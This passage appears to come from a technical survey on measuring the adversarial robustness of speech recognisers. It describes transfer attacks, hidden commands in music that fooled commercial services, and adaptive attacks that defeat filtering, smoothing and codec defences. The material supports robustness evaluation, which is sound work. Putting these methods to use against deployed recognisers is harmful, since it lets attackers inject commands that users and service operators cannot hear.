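They also conclude that the choice of what to alter matters more than access to gradients, and say the noise-mixing attack sounds poor because it works on the waveform. But PGD also works on the waveform, and its audio scored 3.73, against 1.24 for noise mixing. So there are much quieter harmful perturbations of the waveform that the evolutionary search failed to find. This is evidence that gradients matter a great deal when an attack has to adjust tens of thousands of samples.

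### Why norms don't fit regenerated speech

GATAS produces a new waveform instead of adding a small signal to an existing one, so the size of the difference between the new waveform and the original has little to do with what people hear. For example, delaying a steady 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds, half of one cycle, leaves it sounding the same but lines up its peaks with the original's troughs. The difference between the two tones then has twice the amplitude of the original, which gives an SNR of −6 dB. A synthesiser that shifts a vowel by a few milliseconds can cause the same problem.

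A PESQ limit avoids this, but it does not show that people still hear the original words. If the new audio sounds like "heiks", then "Heiks" may be a reasonable transcription of a changed pronunciation. The volunteers rated how coherent and meaningful the sentences were, giving GATAS 3.86 and the unaltered speech 4.01. A listener could find a sentence coherent and still have heard a different word, so a transcription test would be better evidence. The 98% success rate should therefore not appear beside results for norm-bounded attacks as if both measured the same weakness.

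Query-based tests that state a norm or an SNR seem to be very rare for current recognisers. The 2025 and 2026 research includes similar tests, but none that searches by querying Whisper or a current hosted service within such a limit and reports the resulting WER. *TransferBreaker* includes a gradient-free method, Square Attack, which changes random patches of time and frequency at an SNR of 27 dB and keeps the changes that raise the WER. The paper reports it only in combination with a gradient-based attack, and tests the resulting audio on fine-tuned models that the search never queried. Xie and colleagues tested Whisper small at 20 dB, also with perturbations built on other models. It is therefore unknown how many errors a patient attacker could cause in gpt-transcribe with a 40 dB perturbation.

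### Repeating a hosted test

The older results describe services as they were in 2021 and 2023, and providers can replace a model without changing the name of the service. Cheng and colleagues note that audio from Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack on commercial recognisers, stopped working on later versions. Zheng and colleagues suspected an update when an attack on Microsoft's speaker identification did worse than its inventors had reported. A new search for perturbations might succeed just as easily on an updated model, so the failure of an old recording doesn't show that the model is more robust.

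Devil's Whisper also shows how hard it is to explain why results differ. Guo and colleagues list it as succeeding on 10 out of 10 commands against Google's service, whereas Zheng and colleagues got 5 out of 10 when they ran it themselves. The commands differed, and the service may have changed between the tests. Nobody outside Google can rerun the earlier version to find out which mattered.

Processing before the recogniser adds uncertainty. A service may resample the audio, compress it or remove parts that its speech detector classes as silence, without telling the customer. Zheng and colleagues found that converting Occam's audio from 16,000 to 12,000 samples per second and back again stopped the attack. PhantomSound was less sensitive, and between 63% and 92% of its perturbations, depending on the service, still worked after a reduction to 8,000 samples per second. A query-based search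 adapts to whatever processing is in place, because every query passes through it. If the provider later changes that processing, the saved audio may fail even though the recogniser is the same.

Speech detection also affects the score. When a service returns an empty transcript, its speech detector may have dropped the audio before it reached the recogniser. The customer loses the words either way, but an evaluator comparing the recognisers themselves should report empty transcripts separately.

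Providers can also limit how many requests a customer sends, and their terms may restrict security testing. Cheng and colleagues warn that many queries with similar audio could trigger a provider's intrusion defences. If this stops a search, the result reflects the provider's monitoring, not the recogniser's robustness. An evaluator should first get the provider's permission and agree on a query limit high enough for the test.

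Other researchers can at least check a hosted result if the evaluator saves the altered audio, the full responses, the dates and any model version the service reports. If the evaluator also sends the same clean recordings throughout the test, changes in their transcripts might reveal some updates to the recogniser. Sending each altered recording several times would show whether the error is stable.

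A local copy of Whisper avoids a hosted service's fees, limits and silent updates. An evaluator could run the transcript-only search on it at an SNR of 40 dB, with budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, and run PGD on the same recordings. If PGD raised the WER by 30 points and the search raised it by only 3, a 3-point rise from the search on a hosted service would be very weak evidence of robustness.

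## Attacks built on another model, and the gap to white-box results

An evaluator who has neither a recogniser's weights nor the budget for thousands of queries per recording can still run a transfer test. They build the perturbation on a surrogate model, then send the altered recording to the recogniser under test. Each recording needs only two transcriptions, one of the clean audio and one of the altered audio, so even a hosted service is affordable to test on thousands of recordings.

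The evaluator has to fix everything about the file before the target transcribes it, including the perturbation budget, the number of steps and which version to send. Someone who tries ten files on the target and reports only the one that worked has used ten queries. If each file independently had a 40% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰).

### Why perturbations overfit their surrogate

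The linear estimate from the first section also shows why transfer is difficult. If gₛ is the surrogate's gradient and gₜ the target's, a small perturbation δ that points along gₛ changes the target's loss by about

gₜ · δ = ‖gₜ‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack on the target has a cosine of 1. Suppose the cosine for a surrogate is 0.1. The perturbation then raises the target's loss by a tenth as much as a white-box perturbation of the same energy, or as much as a white-box perturbation 20 dB quieter. For a ten-second recording, it is still about 40 times as effective as random noise. A transferred perturbation can therefore do far more harm than noise and still greatly understate the worst case.

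A long search can make the problem worse, because later steps may exploit details that only the surrogate has. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) tracked targeted attacks on wav2vec 2.0 with and without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Without dropout, the target sentence became probable on the surrogate much sooner, but the perturbation worked considerably worse on other models.

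Early attempts to transfer attacks between speech recognisers mostly failed. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, reports that most attack papers had not tested transfer and that those that had were largely unsuccessful. According to Olivier and colleagues, earlier research found almost no targeted transfer even between copies of DeepSpeech2 trained with the same settings and random seed. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the perturbations had overfitted DeepSpeech and that more robust ones might transfer.

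### Momentum, variance tuning and ensembles

With momentum, each step of the attack in *TransferBreaker* is

m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁

δ ← δ + α · sign(m), with every sample then clipped to between −ε and ε

where m is the running total, μ sets how quickly old gradients fade and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose the slope at one sample alternates between 6 and −4, ignoring the scaling. Plain projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the sample up and down by the same amount and makes no progress. With μ = 0.9, m settles into alternating between about 12.6 and 7.4, so every step goes up. The attack follows the small but steady slope and ignores the larger fluctuation, which is more likely to be a quirk of the surrogate.

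Variance tuning also uses gradients from points near the current perturbation. At each step it calculates

v = average gradient at nearby points − gradient at the current point

and adds v to the gradient in the next step. If the slope at the current point is unusual, the correction moves it towards the slope of its surroundings. The extra gradients are expensive: with 20 nearby points, 50 steps take 1,050 gradient calculations instead of 50.

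An ensemble attack uses several surrogates and, in its simplest form, sums their losses. Suppose the gradients of four surrogates each have a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient and are otherwise unrelated. Their average has a cosine of about 0.2 with the target's gradient, because the unrelated parts partly cancel. The attack then needs about 6 dB less perturbation energy to have the same effect on the target.

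These methods don't always help much. *TransferBreaker* compares several on a version of Whisper medium trained to resist transferred attacks. In Polish, 1,000 steps of plain PGD gave a word error rate (WER) of 22.5%. Fifty steps with momentum gave 24.2%, and adding small random changes to the audio at each step gave 26.0%. In Portuguese, the same three attacks gave 25.3%, 21.7% and 24.9%, so plain PGD did best.

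### Transfer between self-supervised recognisers

Olivier and colleagues found that attacks transferred much better between models pretrained on unlabelled speech (self-supervised pretraining). They attacked 85 LibriSpeech recordings, each with a target sentence of similar length, using the combined loss of two surrogate models, wav2vec 2.0 large and HuBERT large. They ran each attack for 10,000 steps and kept the perturbation that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec base, which they had not used to compute gradients. The average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 30 dB.

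The targeted score in the table is 1 minus the WER against the chosen sentence, with a minimum of zero. The last column is the WER against the correct transcript, capped at 100%.

| Recogniser | Speech used in pretraining | Targeted score | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec large | Audiobooks | 66% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Audiobooks | 50.7% | 100% |
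| WavLM base | Audiobooks and other sources | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |

The surrogates' targeted scores were 88.0% and 87.2%, so HuBERT XLarge was almost as easy to control without access to its weights as the surrogates were with access to theirs. The targeted attack failed on the recognisers without self-supervised pretraining. Olivier and colleagues suspect that such pretraining leads different models to learn similar features, which a perturbation can exploit in all of them.

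Attacks that failed to make the other recognisers output a chosen sentence still caused transcription errors. Speech2Text's word error rate rose from 3.5% to 63.3% on audio meant to make it output a particular sentence. The tests did not include Whisper.

### From three surrogates to commercial services

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, combined DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo to hide commands in four-second music clips. They averaged each model's gradient over several copies of the audio with random noise and missing samples, and added momentum. One version used the gradient of one randomly chosen model at each step. The other combined all three gradients and gave less weight to the larger ones, so that no model dominated.

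They made 20 clips for four commands. The random version worked with 14 clips on Alibaba's service, 12 on iFlytek's and 15 on Baidu's, an average success rate of 68%. The weighted version averaged 58%. On the same services, CommanderSong, an older attack built on Kaldi alone, averaged 23%, and Qin and colleagues' masked attack, built on Lingvo, never worked.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several surrogates, because the older perturbations had different sizes. Guo, Sun and colleagues report no SNR for their own clips. They note that CommanderSong's perturbations were about twice as large as those of the attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo, so its better transfer may be partly due to louder perturbations.

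In a separate experiment, they added random noise at each iteration while attacking Kaldi. With the noise limit at 20,000 16-bit amplitude units, the clips worked 11 or 12 times out of 20 on each service, but the noise completely covered the music. They also tested every clip on the services every ten iterations and counted it as a success if any of about 200 tests worked. These results therefore come from a search that queried the services, although the gradients came from another model.

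### ZQ-Attack

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used four small NVIDIA recognisers as surrogates, two based on convolutions and two on Transformers. Their method, ZQ-Attack, has three stages:

1. Synthesise the target command, add it to a song and find the position and lowest volume at which all four surrogates still transcribe the command.
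2. Adjust the perturbation on each surrogate in turn, in a new random order each time, taking account of the changes made for the surrogates before it.
3. Save every version that makes all four surrogates output the exact command.

The method allows larger changes where the song is louder, in proportion to each sample's amplitude. It produced at least one working clip for each of the ten commands on every system tested.

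| Target | Average SNR |
|---|---|
| Speech services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI | 21.9 dB |
| 16 open recognisers | 19.7 dB |
| Whisper large | 23.7 dB |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.5 dB |
| Siri and Alexa, through a loudspeaker | 15.8 dB |

ZQ-Attack's success rate rose from 81% with one surrogate to 99% with two and 100% with four, averaged over the possible choices of surrogates. The perturbations from four surrogates were also 5.4 dB quieter than those from one, close to the 6 dB in the simple estimate above. The agreement may be a coincidence, since ZQ-Attack starts from a spoken command and not from a gradient.

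At 23.7 dB, ZQ-Attack's perturbations for Whisper large had about twice as much energy relative to the original audio as Olivier and Raj's white-box ones, which averaged 26.6 dB. The tests differ too much for this small gap to show that losing access to the model makes little difference. ZQ-Attack used short commands and songs, and a command counted as a success if any one of its clips worked. In a test with 20 other commands, the SNR for the same command often differed between services, so Fang and colleagues must have reported different clips for different targets. An attacker who could send only one file would probably succeed less often. For Siri and Alexa, an average of 6.6 of the ten clips per command worked, even though Fang and colleagues played each up to three times.

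Because ZQ-Attack starts from a spoken command, the recogniser may partly be transcribing real speech that is hard to hear under the music. In a test with headphones, 38 listeners called the attacked songs normal only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the unaltered songs. They heard someone talking in the attacked songs 46% of the time. ZQ-Attack therefore shows that commands can transfer to very different recognisers, but it doesn't show that imperceptible commands can.

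### Changing speech features instead of the waveform

Liao and colleagues took a different approach to transfer. They suspected that perturbations overfit because waveform attacks adjust individual samples, so they altered a more general description of the speech and generated new audio from it. A frozen copy of WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, turns the recording x into a sequence of feature vectors q. The attack adds a perturbation δ to these features, and a vocoder, a network that generates audio from features, produces the new waveform:

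q = E(x)

attacked audio = V(q + δ), with ‖δ‖ / ‖q‖ ≤ 0.1

E is WavLM and V is the vocoder, HiFi-GAN. The attack backpropagates through Whisper small, the vocoder and the features to find a δ that makes the correct transcript less probable. Two penalties discourage sudden jumps between neighbouring feature vectors and extra energy above 6,000 Hz. Each recording takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds on one GPU.

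The limit of 0.1 applies to WavLM's features and sets no limit on the waveform, so it is not equivalent to an SNR of 20 dB. As with other regenerated speech, an ε or an SNR would be a poor measure of what people hear.

The attack built on Whisper small produced these WERs on LibriSpeech:

| Recogniser | Role | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Surrogate | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | Unseen target | 53.0% |
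| wav2vec 2.0 | Unseen target | 42.1% |
| HuBERT | Unseen target | 39.8% |

The vocoder itself caused few of the errors. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, Whisper small's WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the original recordings. The attack kept most of its effect on recognisers trained to resist waveform attacks.

On the surrogate, the feature attack was no stronger than the best waveform attacks, which had reached almost 79%. But the waveform attacks transferred much less well, which suggests that success on a surrogate is a poor predictor of success on other models. Liao and colleagues report that the feature attack's WER averaged 26.6 points higher than that of the strongest waveform or prefix attack, and that most of the rival attacks barely affected HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

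The choice of WavLM may explain part of the transfer to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. All three models learned from unlabelled speech, and Olivier and colleagues found that perturbations transfer well between such models. The 53.0% on Whisper large, which did not learn this way, is better evidence that the method transfers generally. Repeating the test with features from a differently trained model would show how much the choice of WavLM matters.

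### Matching attacks by predicted quality

Liao and colleagues chose each attack's settings by trying several on separate recordings. Among the settings that met the 2.5 threshold for predicted quality described earlier, they took the one with the highest WER on the surrogate. They chose without using the targets' transcripts, as a transfer test requires.

A minimum score does not make the attacks sound equally good, because each can end up anywhere above it.

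| Audio | DNSMOS | NISQA | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| Feature attack | 2.95 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| PGD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.31 |
| PGD with momentum | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| PGD with momentum and variance tuning | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.53 |

Both attacks with momentum only just passed the threshold. The rule selected ε = 0.02, the largest value tried, for PGD with and without momentum. As in the earlier example with this ε, the SNR could be as low as 9.5 dB, and the noise would be obvious. The threshold therefore allows clearly audible noise, and the waveform attacks' high WERs on Whisper small were measured on audio of this kind.

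The mismatch doesn't explain why the feature attack transferred better, since the waveform attacks were allowed to sound worse. If anything, a stricter threshold would have widened the gap by forcing the waveform attacks to use quieter perturbations. Choosing settings by their effect on the surrogate may still have handicapped the waveform attacks, because the setting that damages the surrogate most may not transfer best. Choosing the settings on a third model, as Olivier and colleagues did, would be fairer.

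### The loudspeaker test

Liao and colleagues also tested the feature attack in a room. They recorded 100 English utterances from three people, played the attacked versions through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with smartphones. The WER was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean recordings played and re-recorded in the same way. Playback alone therefore caused few errors, and the attack remained effective after it.

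The test used only three voices and a fixed playback volume, and the recogniser isn't specified. If it was Whisper small, the attack was white-box and the result doesn't demonstrate transfer. The test included no waveform attack for comparison, so it can't show whether altering features makes an attack more likely to survive playback. The attacker also had to replace the speaker's voice with a finished recording, so the result doesn't apply to someone talking live in the room, whose original speech would also reach the microphone.

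### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The WER fell from 75.4% on Whisper small to 53.0% on Whisper large, but the difference of 22 points isn't the cost of losing access to Whisper large. The two models may differ in robustness, as Whisper small and large-v2 did in Speech Robust Bench. The black-box gap has to compare two attacks on the same target:

black-box gap = WER under the attack built on the target − WER under the attack built elsewhere

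Both attacks should also use the same recordings, perturbation budget, goal and scoring rule. If the white-box attack aims for any error and the transferred one for a chosen sentence, the gap will partly reflect how much harder one goal is than the other. The attacks must also use the same number of gradient calculations and try the same number of files per recording. An evaluator may give the transferred attack extra surrogates or computation, as a real attacker might, but should then report how much this changed the results.

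Xie and colleagues' results for their real-time attack allow such a comparison between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They trained one perturbation generator on each model and tested both generators on both models, always at 20 dB. Xie and colleagues group the results by surrogate. Grouping them by target gives the gap directly:

| Speech heard first | HuBERT, built on HuBERT | HuBERT, built on wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0, built on wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0, built on HuBERT |
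|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 21.2% | 19.1% | 35.6% | 12.0% |
| 2 seconds | 25.2% | 19.0% | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| 3 seconds | 14.6% | 11.6% | 22.7% | 7.4% |
| 4 seconds | 15.0% | 9.1% | 20.6% | 6.7% |

On HuBERT, the generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 came within 2 to 6 points of HuBERT's own. When the roles were reversed, the gap was 14 to 29 points. The size of the gap can therefore depend on which of the two models the evaluator attacks. The small gap on HuBERT may also mean that its own generator was poorly trained, since a proper white-box attack should have done better than either generator.

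*TransferBreaker* has the closest comparison for Whisper. It attacks fine-tuned copies of Whisper medium and a large wav2vec 2.0 model with the same 50-step method, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and varies only the model that supplies the gradients. All the targets had gone through the paper's defensive training, as had the imitation models in the third and fourth rows.

| Model that supplies the gradients | Whisper, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
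|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 15.1% | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| The public model | 24.2% | 21.7% | 24.8% | 32.7% |
| An imitation trained on different recordings | 44.1% | 44.7% | 40.7% | 48.9% |
| An imitation trained on the same recordings | 48.6% | 49.1% | 45.2% | 53.4% |
| The target itself | 57.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% | 61.0% |

Attacks built on the public model alone produced 15% to 27% of the rise in WER that the white-box attack caused. Attacks built on an imitation trained on the same data, with only the random seed changed, produced 75% to 80%. The gap is unusually wide here because the defence trained the targets to withstand attacks built on the public model. Someone testing the finished recogniser from outside wouldn't know that, and could easily mistake the 24.2% error rate for the worst case.

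### When a low score reflects the surrogate

Xie and colleagues' results on Whisper small are easy to misread in the same way. The researchers attribute the model's low WER mainly to its architecture and conclude that perturbations do not transfer effectively between CTC and encoder-decoder models.

Whisper small is not robust, however. Liao and colleagues raised its WER to 61% using plain PGD with its gradients. Their budget was looser, and they perturbed the whole recording instead of three seconds, so comparing this result with the transferred attack's doesn't isolate the effect of white-box access. But the results do show that a model with a WER of 4% or 5% under a transferred attack can still be severely vulnerable to a white-box one. The feature attack also transferred in the opposite direction, from Whisper to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

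An evaluator can reduce this risk by using surrogates from several model families and keeping the worst transcript for each recording. The attack should first succeed on its own surrogates, and then on a local model that did not supply gradients. If it fails on that local model, a low error rate on a hosted service is very weak evidence that the service is robust. The evaluator can also attack the local model directly to measure what share of its white-box error the transferred attack produced. That share won't be exactly the same for the service, but it gives readers some idea of how loose the lower bound on the service's error may be.

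### Services built on public weights

According to Fang and colleagues, OpenAI's speech service used the public large-v2 model when they tested it. A downloaded copy of the model is the ideal surrogate for such a service, so the white-box WER is the relevant figure even if the service returns only text.

Fine-tuning gives less protection than a company might expect. *TransferBreaker* built perturbations on public models and tried them on ordinary fine-tuned copies, each trained on about 30 hours of speech, without querying the copies. Averaged over four models and three languages, WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The results for the Whisper models were:

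| Fine-tuned model | Polish, clean to attacked | Portuguese, clean to attacked | Arabic, clean to attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6% to 86.7% | 12.5% to 83.6% | 24.7% to 110.0% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 9.6% to 68.4% | 12.6% to 75.8% | 24.9% to 106.1% |

These errors don't come from ordinary sensitivity to noise. Background babble at 15 dB has about 16 times the energy of the 27 dB perturbations, but it raised the WER of the fine-tuned Whisper medium in Polish only from 9.6% to 12.9%.

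More training data gave little protection in a separate test on Polish parliamentary speech. When *TransferBreaker* increased the fine-tuning data for Whisper medium and the wav2vec 2.0 model from 30 to 1,000 hours, WER under attack fell by only 4 or 5 points and remained around 82%. The models went through the data only once, so longer training might have moved them further from the public versions.

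These results don't extend to gpt-transcribe. Outsiders don't know whether it shares any weights with Whisper, so they can't tell in advance how good a surrogate Whisper would be. Perturbations built on Whisper could reveal a weakness in gpt-transcribe if they raised its WER, but if they didn't, gpt-transcribe's worst-case error would remain unknown.

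## Measuring defended recognisers

Most of the recognisers tested so far ran as their developers released them. An operator can also retrain the model or process the audio before the model receives it. The evaluator then has to attack the whole system, f(C(x + δ)), where C is the processing. An adaptive attack takes C into account when computing δ. A non-adaptive attack computes δ on f alone, so it may fail only because C disrupts a perturbation that wasn't designed to pass through it.

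Many defences have looked strong only until someone adapted the attack to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference, all reported to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Adaptive attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

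### Random noise and voting

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes a vote among the outputs. A perturbation much smaller than the noise barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it should barely change the vote.

For a classifier that chooses one of a few labels, this argument leads to a proof. If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, gets the winning label, that label still wins under every perturbation with an L2 norm below

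R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.02 gives a radius of 0.047. Unlike a failed attack, the proof covers perturbations that nobody has found.

Voting on sentences is harder because so many transcripts are possible. In a 2021 study of defences, Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, which leaves no majority. They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a program that lines up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose three noisy copies give "turn the chicken light off", "turn a kitchen light off" and "turn the kitchen light of". Every transcript is wrong, but the word-by-word vote gives "turn the kitchen light off".

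DeepSpeech2's word error rate (WER) on clean speech was 27% when it transcribed one copy with added noise (σ = 0.01). A sentence-level vote over 100 noisy copies left the WER at 27%, while ROVER with 16 copies lowered it to 20%. Training the model on noisy speech helped more, reducing the WER to 11% with one copy and 9% with voting.

### What a smoothing guarantee covers

The proof for labels doesn't apply directly to a word-by-word vote, so Olivier and Raj turned transcription into the yes-or-no question of whether the transcript of a noisy copy has a WER of at most k against some sentence s. If the answer is yes with probability p, it remains yes more than half the time for every perturbation with a norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

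This guarantee applies only to a single noisy copy, not to the result of the vote, and s can be the recogniser's own transcript, which may be wrong. Estimating p precisely enough takes tens of thousands of runs per recording, more than Olivier and Raj could do. They measured WERs by attacking the recogniser, as is done for undefended models.

Even a computationally practical guarantee would cover only very quiet perturbations. Suppose that 10,000 noisy copies of the earlier ten-second clip, which has an L2 norm of 24, all pass the test. Then p is at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, or 0.064 for σ = 0.02. A perturbation of that size has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 51.5 dB, whereas one at 35 dB has a norm nearly seven times as large. A million copies, all passing, would increase the radius only to about 4.3σ.

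In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) obtained similar guarantees for one-second recordings of spoken keywords. The median guarantee covered perturbations at least 66 dB quieter than the recording with the strongest smoothing noise, and at least 84 dB quieter with the weakest. For five-second recordings of everyday sounds, the limits were 7 dB stricter. The difference in length accounts for the full 7 dB, because the recording's total energy grows fivefold while the radius stays the same.

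The guarantee also depends on where the defender adds noise. Park and colleagues point out that adding it to a log-Mel spectrogram certifies robustness to changes in the spectrogram, which have no simple equivalent in the waveform. An evaluator who smoothed Whisper's spectrogram therefore could not report the certified radius as a limit on the sound an attacker adds.

### Smoothing on Whisper base

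Olivier and Raj tried smoothing briefly on Whisper base, using projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack.

| Noise added by the defence | Clean WER | WER at 35 dB | WER at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 90.3% | 80.4% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 37.6% | 27.8% |

Smoothing with σ = 0.02 removed more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled the errors on clean speech. Stronger smoothing noise made the transcripts worse in all three conditions. But at 35 dB the attack raised the WER by 26 points with σ = 0.02 and by only 19 with σ = 0.03, so an evaluator who reported only the rise would recommend σ = 0.03, even though its transcripts were worse.

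The true error under attack may be higher than the table shows. The random noise makes each gradient partly random, so an adaptive attack averages the gradients over several noise draws at each step. In the 2021 study, averaging over 16 draws raised one defended model's WER at 35 dB from 29% to 34%. Olivier and Raj don't say whether their attack on smoothed Whisper averaged gradients.

### Filtering out what people cannot hear

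Dompteur, the defended version of Kaldi that Eisenhofer and colleagues built, does not try to prevent every attack. It removes sounds that people can't hear, so that an attacker has to use audible ones. For each short window n and frequency k, it applies the rule

keep the sound if S(n, k) > H(n, k) + m; otherwise set it to zero

where S is the level of the recording, H is the hearing threshold, including masking by louder sounds, and m is a margin in decibels. A margin of 0 removes only what the hearing model classes as inaudible, and larger margins also remove some faint audible sound. Dompteur then discards everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi on the filtered audio.

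Eisenhofer and colleagues tried to make Dompteur transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report", with no limit on the perturbation. The earlier attack by Schönherr and colleagues never succeeded, because it hides its perturbation below the hearing thresholds and Dompteur deletes sound below those thresholds. The results were very different when Eisenhofer and colleagues computed the gradient through both of Dompteur's filters.

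| System | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without hiding | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hiding | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, m = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The clean WER was 5.9% for ordinary Kaldi, 6.1% for Dompteur with m = 0 and 7.8% with m = 14. Removing only the inaudible sound (m = 0) reduced accuracy very little, but it didn't stop any adaptive attacks. The larger margins made attacks much louder or prevented them, but reduced accuracy more.

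Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure compares m = 12 with Kaldi under the hidden attack, so it is based on the two recordings for which the attack on Dompteur succeeded. The results for m = 6 are better evidence because the attack still usually worked. The perturbation at that setting had about three times the energy of the speech. In a listening test with 355 people, the attacks on Dompteur were also easy to tell from clean recordings.

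The search settings also affected the measured success rate. At m = 6, the search succeeded on 10 recordings with the smallest of four step sizes and on 43 with the largest. Taking the best result from all four gave 46. An evaluator who used only the smallest step would have reported a success rate of 20% instead of 92%.

Whisper would probably need further training to benefit from a filter like Dompteur's. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the filtered audio to a version of Kaldi trained on ordinary speech, its WER on clean speech rose from 5.9% to 8.7%. Dompteur's results cover only targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out than untargeted ones.

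Wong and Shen tested a simpler filter on Whisper tiny.en. Removing frequencies above about 6,500 to 7,000 Hz weakened the short sound that silences the model, while mu-law, a common telephone compression method, had no effect. But they had computed the sound without the filter, and an attacker who knew the cut-off could avoid the frequencies above it. The adaptive attack on Kaldi did this when Eisenhofer and colleagues narrowed the frequency band, putting more of its perturbation into the remaining frequencies at about the same overall level. It succeeded less often when they removed everything above 3,000 Hz.

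### Compressing and rebuilding the audio

Compression can also remove a perturbation, because a codec discards detail that it doesn't need to reproduce the speech. Prescott and colleagues tested three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi. Each has an encoder that turns the audio into vectors. The codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. It then matches the remaining difference to the nearest entry in a second codebook, and so on. A decoder rebuilds the waveform from the sum of the chosen entries. A codec that uses few codebooks loses much of the speech, but using many may preserve the perturbation too.

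Under non-adaptive PGD, an intermediate number of codebooks often gave the lowest WER. Prescott and colleagues then ran a standard adaptive attack with a budget five times as large. The table compares the two attacks on Whisper base. The top row has no codec for an attack to adapt to, so both its figures come from ordinary PGD.

| Processing before Whisper | Non-adaptive PGD, ε = 0.001 | Standard adaptive attack, ε = 0.005 |
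|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The defence looks excellent from the last column alone. Whisper base had a WER of 5.25% on clean speech without a codec, so an attack with full knowledge of the system seems to have barely raised the error rate.

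The two columns can't both be close to the worst case. For all three neural codecs, the adaptive attack caused fewer errors than the attack that ignored the codec, despite having more knowledge and a larger budget. It could have caused more errors by using the other attack's perturbations. The adaptive attack covered only half of the 1,000 recordings, but the gaps for EnCodec and DAC are larger than the sampling error.

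### Why the standard adaptive attack failed

The step that chooses the nearest codebook entry gives PGD no usable slope for determining which way to change the audio. Suppose a codebook has just two entries, 0 and 1, and the codec has to represent 0.30, so it chooses 0. If the attacker raises the value to 0.31, the codec still chooses 0, so the slope is zero. At 0.5 the output jumps to 1, and the slope there is undefined.

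Athalye and colleagues devised a common workaround. The attack runs the real codec on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the codec had returned its input unchanged. In the example, this rule gives a slope of 1 everywhere, so it predicts that moving the input from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the output by 0.01, when the true output doesn't change. The rule works well when the output closely follows the input, but it doesn't account for which entries are near enough for a small change to reach. Prescott and colleagues also averaged the loss over eight slightly noisy copies at each step to smooth out the jumps.

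Their stronger attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the hard choice with a weighted blend of the entries e₁, e₂ and so on:

weight of entry j = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σᵢ exp(−‖r − eᵢ‖² / τ)

where r is the vector to represent and τ is a temperature. With τ = 1, the blend for 0.30 is about 0.40, and it changes smoothly as the input changes. With τ = 0.1, it is about 0.02, close to the real codec's answer. The attack lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1 during the search, so it begins with useful slopes and ends near the true system. Prescott and colleagues computed the final WER with the real codec.

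The standard attack only modestly raised the loss it was designed to maximise, even with larger budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD raised its loss much more on both Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The 7% therefore came largely from the standard attack's failure to raise the loss much. An evaluator can measure how far an attack raises its loss before anyone has invented a better attack.

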